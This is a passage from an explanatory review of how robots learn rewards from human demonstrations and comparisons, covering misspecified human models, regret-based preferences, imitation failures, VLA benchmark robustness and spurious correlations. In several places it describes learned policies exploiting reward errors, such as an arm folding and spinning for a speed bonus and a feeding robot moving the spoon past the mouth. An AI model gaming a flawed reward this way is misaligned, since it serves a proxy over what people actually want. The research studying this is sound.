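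Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. When the rewards for some tasks were known, they trained the network to reproduce the person's behaviour on those tasks, then kept it fixed and searched for the rewards that explained her behaviour on the remaining tasks. When no rewards were known, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

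They tested both methods on 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator in small grid worlds. Some were short-sighted, some misjudged the chance of slipping, and half of the 12 also chose actions with Boltzmann noise. The "naive" demonstrator in the table below overvalues nearby rewards and doesn't foresee that they will tempt her. The numbers are the reward a robot earned by planning with the learned reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

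| Demonstrator (Shah and colleagues) | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes Boltzmann | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known | Exact planner, assumes optimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Boltzmann | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
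| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. When the researchers left out the initial training on optimal behaviour, the method without known rewards earned only 2.6%, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

Shah and colleagues were nevertheless disappointed, because the neural network is an imprecise planner. For an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner reached 98.1%, about ten points more than the learned ones, and they judge this loss to be much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their averages favour learning more than that judgement suggests. The exact planner did well with every demonstrator who made no random errors, biased or not, probably because those demonstrators usually still reached the best square. With plain Boltzmann noise, it fell to 8.7%. In these grids, then,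 knowing whether the demonstrator made random errors mattered more than knowing which bias she had.

These experiments all used 8,000 demonstrated policies in simulation. Someone teaching a robot arm gives only a handful of demonstrations, far too few to learn a planner from scratch.

A demonstrator's mistakes can even help the learner infer her reward, if the learner knows the bias behind them. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a person near a hole with a reward on either side of it. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the learner can't tell from her choice which one is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which lets the learner identify it.

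### Not caring and not paying attention

Even a demonstrator who plans without bias can overlook some of what she cares about. In Merker and colleagues' attention model, demonstrations reveal only the product of each feature's weight and its attention level β.

Suppose the two features are how upright the cup is and how far it stays from the laptop. Ann cares about both equally, with weights (1, 1), but watches only how upright the cup is, so her attention is (2, 0). Beth cares only about how upright the cup is, with weights (1, 0), but watches both features, so her attention is (2, 2). Multiplying each weight by the matching attention value gives (2, 0) for both women, so the model predicts the same behaviour for them in every scene.

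Each woman now chooses between two paths. The short path scores 1.0 for uprightness and 0.2 for distance, and the wide path scores 0.9 and 1.0. Both women take the short path 55% of the time, but Ann values the short path at 1.2 and the wide path at 1.9, while Beth values them at 1.0 and 0.9. A robot that mistakes Ann for Beth will always choose the short path, which Ann values 0.7 less than the wide one.

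Partial attention causes a subtler error. If Ann's attention were (2, 0.5), a learner that assumed she watched both features equally would infer weights of (1, 0.25). The robot would then give up four times as much distance from the laptop as Ann would accept for the same gain in uprightness.

This is a small version of the planner problem, with β as the planner, but it is much easier to fix because the learner only needs to know what the person was attending to in some of the demonstrations. If Ann gives a few more demonstrations while watching the laptop, they will reveal how much weight she gives it. This is why Merker and colleagues' robot asks for demonstrations about the features the person seems to have neglected. Neglecting a feature doesn't always harm the learned reward, though. In one of their simulations, the demonstrators ignored the cup's height above the table, and the learned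 reward still scored well from the start, probably because paths that were good on the other three features also tended to be good on height.

### How much damage a small error can do

Every model of human behaviour will be somewhat wrong, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the learned reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both put all policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. A reward that gives every policy the same value is at a distance of 0.5 from any reward that does not.

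The learner cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 if its discount factor differs at all from the person's, or if it is even slightly wrong about the probabilities of each action's outcomes. This follows from the ambiguity described in the previous section. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and the person's is 0.91. Potential shaping that cancels at 0.9 doesn't affect the learner's fit, so the learned reward may contain any amount of it. Suppose the potential is −10,000 while the robot holds a mug and 0 otherwise. If the robot then plans with the correct 0.91, it gains 191 by picking up a mug, holding it for a step and putting it down.

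This example depends on reward values in the thousands. With a potential of −10, the gain would be 0.19. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case, and that restricting the rewards a learner considers might avoid some of the results if the true reward is still included.

Skalse and Abate also prove that the usual models give no guarantee about the learned reward if the person's behaviour departs even slightly from what the model predicts. People with opposite but very weak preferences behave almost alike, but Skalse and Abate's measure of the distance between rewards ignores the strength of preferences, so it can put these people's rewards at the maximum distance. Mistaking one reward for the other does almost no harm in that setting, but it can do great harm in a new environment, as in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's example.

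If the learner misestimates how noisy a Boltzmann-rational person is overall, it scales every reward weight by the same factor. This common error is harmless because the ranking of policies doesn't change. Uneven attention is worse because it changes the weights relative to each other.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they also begin with a worst case. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they can construct a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the learner's model predicts in every state, but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. They do this by giving her a very strong preference for the recorded actions, within a range around each so narrow that her overall behaviour barely changes. Real people's habits are unlikely to match the learner's data this way.

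Hong and colleagues then prove a bound that excludes such cases:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

The left side is the expected squared difference between the learned reward parameters θ̃ and the true ones θ*. KL is a standard measure of how far the person's policy π* is from the model's policy π̃, averaged over the states she visits. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which requires the log-probability of each action to curve downwards by at least c as the parameters vary. Roughly, this means that raising the reward for a goal should never make a person who was heading for it turn away. Many natural biases seem to satisfy this assumption, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where it fails.

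If the assumption holds, a better model of the person gives a smaller bound on the error. The bound can still be too loose to use. For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues show that the KL term is at most

2|A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the assumed and true discount factors. With four actions and rewards of at most 1, confusing 0.50 with 0.51 gives a limit of 0.33. Confusing 0.90 with 0.91 gives 8.9. For comparison, the divergence between always taking one action and choosing at random among four is only 1.4, so a limit of 8.9 says very little.

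The experiments were more encouraging than the formula. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, who underestimated the role of chance, or who were still learning the task, and found that small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, in which players land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then gave the learner models ranging from near-optimal play to this imitation policy. The closer the model was to the imitation policy, the better the learner located the pad.

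In all these tests the learner had to infer a single number, either the value of a goal or the position of the pad, so an error in one weight could not mask an error in another the way it does with Ann and Beth. Hong and colleagues also assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases. A robot that learns weights for four known features, and knows what the person was attending to, is probably closer to the situation Hong and colleagues describe, while a robot that can assign any value to any state is closer to the worst case.

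### What people compare when they choose

Learning a reward function from preferences also requires a model of the person. Researchers who use the Bradley-Terry formula usually assume that people compare the total reward in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people pay more attention to how good the decisions were. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall, and the other shows it scraping along a wall as it escapes a crash. The first clip has the higher total reward because the crash hasn't happened yet, but most people would prefer the second.

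They propose that people compare regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain outcomes, this is

regret(σ) = V*(start) − (total reward in σ + V*(end))

where σ is the clip and V* is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a state. Suppose a robot pays 1 for every step until it reaches a goal, and two clips of two steps both start five steps away from it. In one the robot moves towards the goal and ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In the other it moves away and ends seven steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The total reward is −2 in both clips, and a person who compared totals would choose at random. One who compared regret would pick the first clip 98% of the time.

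If a learner assumes that people judge behaviour by its total reward when they actually judge it by regret, it builds the quality of each decision into the reward it learns. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this error. An action's advantage is how much worse it is than the best action available, so the best action has an advantage of 0. Suppose that in training the best route went through a door, and a detour was worse by 2. If a robot treats these advantages as rewards and somebody locks the door, pushing against the door still has a reward of 0 while the detour has a reward of −2, so the robot will keep pushing.

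Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices between clips identify a reward with the right optimal policies if the choices are based on regret. Choices based on each clip's total reward may fail to identify one when people make no errors, when each clip is a single step, or when tasks can end after different numbers of steps. In the last case, if the two clips always have equal length, as they do in this study, adding 2 to the reward for every step changes no comparison. But it turns a penalty of 1 per step into a gain of 1, so a robot that should hurry to the goal will stay away from it. Comparing clips of different lengths would reveal the added constant.

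Knox and colleagues also collected choices from people in a grid world. Regret predicted these choices better than total reward did, and the rewards learned with it tended to produce better policies. But the task had no randomness, and the regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which novices may not be able to do. When chance affects the outcome, some people may prefer a lucky outcome to a wise decision, and Knox and colleagues suspect that training or the wording of the question can sway them towards either. Most learners still use total reward, partly because it is simpler to work with, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes. To compute regret, the learner must recompute the best possible behaviour whenever it revises the reward.

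### Noticing that no candidate fits

All these methods choose among rewards that the robot can represent. Suppose it has only two candidates, "stay away from the laptop" and "stay close to the table", and a person pushes the arm away from a phone. This push has a probability of 0.1% under the first candidate and 0.01% under the second. If the robot considered them equally likely beforehand, it will be 91% sure of the first, although neither explains the push.

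In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu and colleagues (2020) have the robot estimate β, the person's apparent rationality, together with the reward. A low β means that even the best candidate reward explains the person's actions poorly. If there are 100 ways to push the arm, someone pushing at random would produce this push 1% of the time, ten times as often as the better candidate predicts. The robot therefore settles on a β near zero, where both candidates predict the push about equally well, so it stays close to 50% for each and learns almost nothing from the push. They tested the method on a robot arm with seven joints, using both demonstrations and physical corrections.

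A low β makes the robot cautious but doesn't identify what is wrong. The person may care about something missing from the robot's list of features, or she may just be clumsy. If she repeatedly pushes the arm away from the phone, clumsiness becomes less plausible, but a single β can't distinguish between the two explanations. The check also misses any wrong reward that happens to fit what the person taught, such as "avoid laptops" when a laptop was the only device on the table.

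## What imitation can and cannot copy

The methods described so far infer a reward and then plan with it, so they need a model of how the person chooses her actions. Behavioural cloning does not need such a model because it copies the actions themselves. An engineer records the states in the demonstrations and the action the person took in each, trains a neural network to predict the action from the state, and then lets the network control the robot.

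Training treats the pairs as separate examples, but when the robot acts, each action affects which state comes next. A slightly wrong movement can take the arm somewhere the person never steered it. The network has no examples from there, so its next action is likely to be worse. Researchers call this compounding error.

Suppose the robot has a 0.1% chance at each step of leaving the demonstrated states, and never returns once it has left. In a task of 100 steps, it spends about 5 steps off course on average. In a task of 200 steps, it spends about 19, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the time off course. A robot that always recovered after one step would spend only 0.1 and 0.2 steps off course in the same two tasks.

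A common remedy is DAgger, which runs the robot's own policy, asks the expert what she would have done in the states it reached, and adds her answers to the training data. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) reports that cloning can match the expert without this help if it has enough data and the network can behave exactly as she does. Errors compound when the network can't, for instance because the expert used information that the robot lacks.

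### Braking because the brake light is on

Extra information can also make a cloned policy worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes. Since a driver who is braking usually keeps braking, the light predicts her next action very well. The network may therefore learn to brake only when the light is on, in which case it never starts braking. If the dashboard is covered during training, the network has to rely on the road, and it drives well.

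This is causal confusion, in which the policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions but doesn't cause them. Cloning learns P(a | s), the probability that the driver brakes in recordings where the light is on, but the robot needs P(a | do(s)), the probability that she would brake if somebody else had switched the light on. Testing the network on more recordings of the same driver won't reveal the difference, because the light predicts her braking there too.

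De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the network's input. Policies with this extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but played worse. They also cite earlier driving experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which a policy given the car's past positions predicted the expert better but drove about half as far and collided about twice as often.

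To fix the confusion, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, by blanking inputs at random and telling the network which ones remained. Each subset is a hypothesis about what the expert was responding to. They tested the hypotheses either by running the policies and comparing the total reward of each run, or by asking the expert what she would do in the states where the policies' actions differed most.

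Running the policies identified the right inputs in both control tasks within tens of attempts. It also removed the damage in two of the Atari games and reduced it in the third. Asking the expert questions identified the right inputs in the control tasks but didn't help in the Atari games. So the more successful method needed a score based on the true reward, which a robot that learns only from demonstrations doesn't have. Somebody would have to judge each attempt, and in the car example some attempts would end in crashes.

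### When the robot cannot see what the person sees

With the full mug, the robot has too little information rather than too much. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a driver who watches the tail light of the car in front, while the drone that records her can't see it. In the paper's simplified version, the driver always makes the right choice, but her choices look random to anyone who can't see the light, so a policy that perfectly copies how often she makes each choice is right half the time.

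The same would happen if the mug was full in half of the demonstrations and the person steered wide only when it was full. A robot that couldn't tell full from empty would steer wide half the time, whatever the mug held. If its network were trained to minimise squared error, the robot might average the two paths and take a path between them that the person never used.

Zhang and colleagues prove when the robot can be sure of doing as well as the expert. It must observe some set of variables Z for which

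Y ⊥ X | Z, in the causal diagram without the arrows leaving X

Here X is the action, Y is the outcome the expert cares about, and ⊥ means "is independent of". Removing the arrows that leave X removes the action's own effect. The condition then requires that, once the robot knows Z, nothing else links the expert's choice to the outcome.

The mug fails this condition because its contents affect both the path the person chooses and the harm a spill would do. The condition would hold if she instead steered wide whenever the radio was on. The radio would affect only her choice, so the robot could ignore it, steer wide as often as she does, and get equally good results on average. The condition also holds if the robot observes everything the person bases her choice on.

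This test uses only the diagram. Zhang and colleagues show that the recorded data sometimes make imitation possible when the diagram alone cannot guarantee it. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the analysis to tasks with several actions in a row. Inferring a reward doesn't avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that the usual methods for doing so also assume that the robot sees what the expert saw.

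### When history helps

A robot that can't see into a mug may still feel its weight after lifting it. Swamy and colleagues study when a record of past observations and actions lets the robot catch up with a better-informed expert. In their setting, the hidden fact stays the same throughout an attempt. To catch up, the robot must be able to work out this fact from what it observes and recover from its early mistakes.

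A choice between five options, one of which is right, illustrates the difficulty. The expert knows which one is right, but the robot gets only a noisy signal after each choice. Suppose the expert picks the right option 95% of the time and the signal is correct 80% of the time. The robot picks an option at random, and the signal is negative.

A cloned policy treats its own past actions as the expert's. Because the expert would rarely pick a wrong option, the policy treats its first choice as strong evidence and assigns an 83% probability that the option was right. It then picks the same option again, which raises that probability. A learner that correctly treats the first choice as a guess assigns a probability of 6%.

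Swamy and colleagues call this repetition "latching". In some of their simulations, the cloned policy was still repeating its first choice after 2,000 steps, and so was right in only a fifth of the attempts. In others, it matched the expert, but a small change in the noise could make it fail. A learner that treated its own actions correctly matched the expert whenever the signal carried any information.

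A similar effect appeared in two simulated running tasks where only the expert knew the target speed from the start. Giving the cloned policy the last five steps of history lowered its reward, while DAgger's reward did not fall as sharply. There is also a proven limit on how far each method can fall behind the expert in the long run. The limit for cloning includes all errors, even early ones, while the limit for DAgger and for methods that match the expert's reward includes only errors that persist. This advantage depends on being able to correct early mistakes, so it wouldn't help a robot that spilled the coffee before it noticed the weight.

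### Large robot policies in changed scenes

Most large robot policies today are vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a network pretrained on images and text, then train it to imitate robot demonstrations. A common test is LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks with 50 demonstrations each. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists several policies that score above 97%, some with no earlier training on robot data. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the training tasks with barely visible shifts in the objects' positions.

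*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies on altered versions of the same tasks. The table gives percentage success rates for three of them.

| What changed (Fei and colleagues) | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
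| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

We can't tell from a low success rate whether the robot pursued the wrong goal or lacked the skill to reach the right one. The camera results look mostly like a perception problem. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without a camera on the robot's wrist scored only 16.8% from new viewpoints, although it had learned the same tasks.

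Other tests do suggest a wrong goal. Fei and colleagues changed the object named in instructions such as "pick up the alphabet soup" to the tomato sauce, which was also in the scene. Success fell nearly to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the old task. With no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT performed about as well as before on one group of tasks. This also makes the scores for reworded instructions hard to interpret, because the task stayed the same and a policy that ignored the new wording could still succeed.

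Zhou and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they replaced the instruction with random letters. When they removed the target object, the robot reached for where the object had been. OpenVLA and π0 always failed when they moved the object by more than 0.2 units in the simulator, and the newer π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4. These failures are hard to classify as a wrong goal or a lack of skill, because the policy has learned a movement that achieved the goal in one layout and may have no separate representation of the goal.

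Lifting a heavier mug is a clearer test of skill. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, made simulated containers heavier, as if they were full, and either mentioned the contents in the instruction or showed them in the image. Six policies attempted 23 tasks. Most lifted the heavier objects the same way as before and failed more often. In one case, π0.5 dropped a white mug whose mass had risen from 16.5 to 186.1 grams. Three policies changed their movements, but in response to the new words or pixels rather than the weight. The goal hadn't changed, and the policies could in principle tell from the instruction or image that the mug was full, but the LIBERO demonstrations hadn't taught them to lift it differently.

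Newer policies handle altered scenes better. *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) compared nine policies with a simple lookup on LIBERO and on 420 of the LIBERO-Plus variants. The lookup finds the moments in the demonstrations that most resemble the current one and blends the movements that followed.

| Policy (Grachev and colleagues) | LIBERO, % | LIBERO-Plus, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
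| π0.5 | 97.7 | 85.5 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.5 | 82.6 |
| X-VLA | 94.5 | 64.5 |
| π0-FAST | 90.6 | 25.7 |
| Lookup, no policy training | 91.7 | 82.4 |

The lookup beat seven of the nine policies on the altered tasks. It has no representation of what the task is for, so a score of about 80% on LIBERO-Plus is weak evidence that a policy has learned the goal. When Grachev and colleagues removed the instruction from the lookup, it still succeeded about 65% of the time. So in many LIBERO tasks, the scene alone determines what the robot should do, which may explain why policies learn to ignore the instruction.

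*ΔWAM* (2026) reports an even higher LIBERO-Plus score for its own method, 87.8% overall and 96.2% when starting poses are changed. The low scores from 2025 therefore don't represent the best current policies. But LIBERO-Plus keeps the original goal in every variant, so these gains don't show whether the newer policies would pick up the tomato sauce when asked.

### Why more data may not remove a shortcut

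These failures can persist with larger datasets, which developers often hope will fix them. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes assembled from many smaller datasets. In a simulator, they asked three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went for a Coke can instead. Both tasks were in the collection, but in different datasets with different-looking scenes. The policies pursued the wrong goal because the training data linked the scene's appearance to the task.

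Xing and colleagues measure how strongly such a link can form. Suppose two equally large datasets share no tasks and no camera viewpoints, and within each one task and viewpoint are independent. The link between them, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of tasks and of viewpoints in both datasets, measured in bits. If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the viewpoint completely determines the task. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, C is 8 and the link falls to one third.

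Variety in demonstrations helps only if it occurs within each task. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, a small vision-language-action model's success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

Researchers trained π0 on a real arm to do two tasks with different objects, each recorded by a different camera. When they swapped the cameras, the robot often performed the wrong task and succeeded only 20% of the time. They then added demonstrations with a third object, recorded by both cameras. Success on the swapped combinations rose to 75%, and the robot stopped performing the wrong task. The new demonstrations never showed the original objects from the other camera, but they did show that the viewpoint doesn't determine the task. Generating artificial images from the missing viewpoints instead raised success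 from 20% to 55%. The experiment was small, and someone had to suspect that the camera was the problem before choosing what data to add.

### Choosing between imitation and an inferred reward

The main argument for inferring a reward is that the robot can plan again when the scene changes, but this helps only if the reward is right. Rolland and colleagues' learned rewards still produced the right policy under new winds. But when Palan and colleagues inferred rewards from demonstrations alone, their robots often made no attempt to reach the goal in a new layout.

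De Haan and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons of cloning and GAIL on the same demonstrations. GAIL trains a second network to distinguish the robot's behaviour from the expert's and uses that network's output as a reward. In a simulated hopping task, GAIL overcame the causal confusion that had damaged the cloned policy, but it needed about 1,500 practice attempts. In the Atari games, it did no better than chance. GAIL probably succeeded at hopping more because of practice than because it had a reward, since the robot experiences the results of its own mistakes. DAgger offers similar practice without inferring a reward, though it needs an expert who can answer questions. The comparison also took place in the training environment, so it did not test planning again in a new one.

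Imitation has the advantage that no planner searches for behaviour that exploits an error in the reward. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot exploited such an error by moving the spoon past the mouth. Grachev and colleagues found that the movements of the VLAs they could compare were closer to the training demonstrations than held-out demonstrations were. That makes strange new behaviour less likely, but it also limits what the robot can do when a new scene requires a new movement.

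Imitation also improves with more data, if the data vary in the right ways. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful trajectories from varied scenes, and its overall score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its score rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with new camera viewpoints, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses. The extra training data varied in the same ways as the test, so these results don't show how the policy would handle a kind of change missing from that data.

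Imitation is therefore probably the better choice when the demonstrations cover the situations the robot will meet, especially if nobody can write down the features that matter. An inferred reward is more useful when the layout changes but the goal still depends on features the robot can measure, and the robot can predict the effects of its actions well enough to plan. The LIBERO tests can't show how large that benefit is for household tasks, because none of the policies tested infers a reward from the demonstrations and plans with it.

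## How accidental correlations enter a reward learned from few examples

An inferred reward helps a robot in a new scene only if the reward is correct. Inferred rewards are often wrong because of spurious correlations, which are links between a feature and success that hold by chance in the training data but are not part of what the person wants.

### The laptop that never moved

Suppose a person teaches a robot to carry a mug at a table where the laptop always stands at the left edge. The arm's distance x from the laptop then always equals its distance y from the edge, so the reward w₁x + w₂y equals (w₁ + w₂)x and only the sum of the weights matters. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) therefore give the same score to any given path at that table, whether it was used in training or is new, so testing the robot there can't distinguish them.

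The learner still has to return one set of weights. Many learners penalise large weights, usually by adding up their squares. This sum is 1 for (1, 0) and for (0, 1), but only 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), so the learner returns (0.5, 0.5). This gives the laptop and the edge equal weight, although nothing in the data supports an even split.

Then somebody moves the laptop, and the robot has to choose between two routes. The left route is 0.8 from the laptop and 0.2 from the edge, and the right route is 0.2 from the laptop and 0.8 from the edge.

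| Learned weights (laptop, edge) | Reward for the left route | Reward for the right route | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.2 | Left |
| (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.8 | Right |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |

If the person cared only about the laptop, the robot with weights (0, 1) loses 0.6. The robot with equal weights loses 0.3 on average if it tosses a coin.

In a real room the laptop would shift a little between demonstrations, so the two distances would differ slightly and the data would favour the right weights, but only weakly. If the distances differ by a hundredth as much as they do after the move, the learner needs roughly ten thousand times as many comparisons to tell the weights apart. With fewer comparisons, the penalty keeps the learned weights close to the even split.

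Reward functions for language models can fail in the same way. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives response length and style as examples of features that can raise a learned reward without affecting the true one.

### What thousands of comparisons did not teach

Tien and colleagues learned rewards from 52,326 comparisons per task. These rewards ranked more than 92% of test pairs correctly but often produced bad policies. They varied several possible causes of this gap.

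In the reaching task, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to the target. In the scratching task, the robot has to touch the right spot on a person's arm, move along it and not press too hard. For each of the three tasks, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, then replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones to get a mixture of good and bad trajectories. Every pair of trajectories gave one comparison.

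| Comparisons (trajectories) | Reaching: test accuracy / success | Feeding: test accuracy / success | Scratching: test accuracy / success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 780 (40) | 93.9% / 4.0% | 89.1% / 5.7% | 86.9% / 0.0% |
| 7,140 (120) | 96.2% / 5.3% | 96.0% / 43.7% | 91.8% / 0.3% |
| 52,326 (324) | 96.6% / 10.0% | 97.6% / 60.3% | 92.8% / 1.3% |

More data helped a lot in the feeding task and very little in the other two. The largest set has 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest but only eight times as many trajectories, so it is less varied than you might expect from the number of comparisons.

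In one experiment, a robot arm had to reach a target. The true reward depended only on distance to the target and motor effort, but the learner also received joint angles and speeds, which served as distractor features. In the training data, the arm happened to move slightly faster in high-reward states, so the learned reward included a small bonus for speed, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Its behaviour improved drastically when the researchers removed the irrelevant inputs, and was worse when they left more of them in.

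Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in the feeding task, where the learner misused a relevant input, the difference in position between the spoon and the mouth.

The researchers tested label noise by simulating four people who compare pairs of clips. One follows the Bradley-Terry formula, one gives more weight to the end of a clip, one skips pairs when both clips are bad, and one gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Noise made the policies much worse, but test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels for the person who follows Bradley-Terry and the one who skips pairs. Some rewards with a validation accuracy of 99.5% produced worse behaviour than others that were trained on less data and scored 98.5%.

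The result for the Bradley-Terry person is surprising because the learner's model of her was exactly right. In Skalse and colleagues' theorems, her errors help, because the learner can infer from them how strong her preferences are. But those theorems assume unlimited comparisons of every possible fragment. Here the learner saw each pair once, and fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong. A larger dataset seemed to make the policy worse, although the proportion of wrong labels barely changed.

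In one version of the feeding task, the learner couldn't observe the food, although the preferences depended on it. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded in 4.0% of attempts, compared with 97.3% when the learner observed everything relevant. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food, so the robot had enough information to do the task, but the learner couldn't work out the goal from it.

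Reward learning failed on the scratching task even with perfect labels, full information and no distractors. Performance improved drastically once the researchers added an input that recorded whether the robot had just made a proper scratch. The network's existing inputs already contained enough information to determine this, but it seems to have relied on simpler patterns that held throughout most trajectories.

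### Why optimisation finds the mistakes

A small error in a learned reward can be hard to detect in the training data. Suppose the reaching robot's learned reward adds 0.01 for each unit of joint speed. If speeds in the training data stay below 5, the bonus never exceeds 0.05 and rarely changes which trajectory ranks higher. At a speed of 500, the bonus is 5, which may be more than the robot gets for reaching the target. In the experiment, the spinning policy received a learned reward of 45.0, while a good policy would have received 3.4. Under the true reward, the spinning policy scored −42.7 and the good one −5.6.

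A policy can exploit errors in a learned reward without looking for them, because it picks the option with the highest estimated reward. Suppose a robot knows one movement that is worth 1 and has 1,000 unfamiliar movements to choose from, all worth 0. Its estimates for the unfamiliar movements are right on average, with a typical error of 0.5. The highest of those 1,000 estimates will be about 1.6, so the robot chooses that movement over the good one. Training corrects large errors where data are plentiful, so the highest estimates tend to lie where data are scarce.

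Tien and colleagues measured this effect in the feeding task with EPIC, a distance between reward functions that is 0 when they are equivalent. EPIC depends on which states the researcher uses for the comparison. On the states in the training data, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels, at 0.136 against 0.165. On the states the robot visited when trained on the learned reward, the reward learned from noisy labels was farther from the true one, at 0.164 against 0.130. Similarly, making the network larger brought the learned reward closer to the true one on the training data but moved it farther away on the states the robot visited.

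Optimising a learned reward can also do harm in familiar situations. Suppose a robot divides its time between putting away cups, wiping the table and standing idle. The person cares only about the cups, but the learned reward gives 2 for cups, 3 for wiping and 0 for standing idle. The robot starts with 10% of its time on cups and 10% on wiping, and shifts its time in whatever direction raises the learned reward fastest. At first it spends more time on both tasks and less standing idle. When no idle time is left, it spends 26% on cups and 74% on wiping. It can then raise the learned reward further only by taking time from cups, and it eventually stops putting them away.

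Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give this geometric explanation for why training on an imperfect reward often helps at first and then hurts. They generated many small decision problems with pairs of true and imperfect rewards, and increased how strongly the policy optimised the imperfect one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so the pattern is common but far from universal, at least for randomly generated rewards. They also derive a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the fall. The cup robot could have stopped when its idle time ran out. But knowing when to stop requires some estimate of how much the true reward might differ from the imperfect one, and high accuracy on the training data doesn't provide that.

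### When a small error guarantees small regret

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that a learned reward can become as accurate as we like on its data and still produce a bad policy. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and that people follow the Bradley-Terry formula. After n comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned weights ŵ satisfy

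‖ŵ − w‖_Σ ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

Here w is the true list of weights and C is a constant. The left side is the typical error, over the comparisons in the data, in the predicted reward difference between the two options. This error shrinks towards zero as n grows, but at the table with the laptop at the edge, it is already zero for all three sets of weights.

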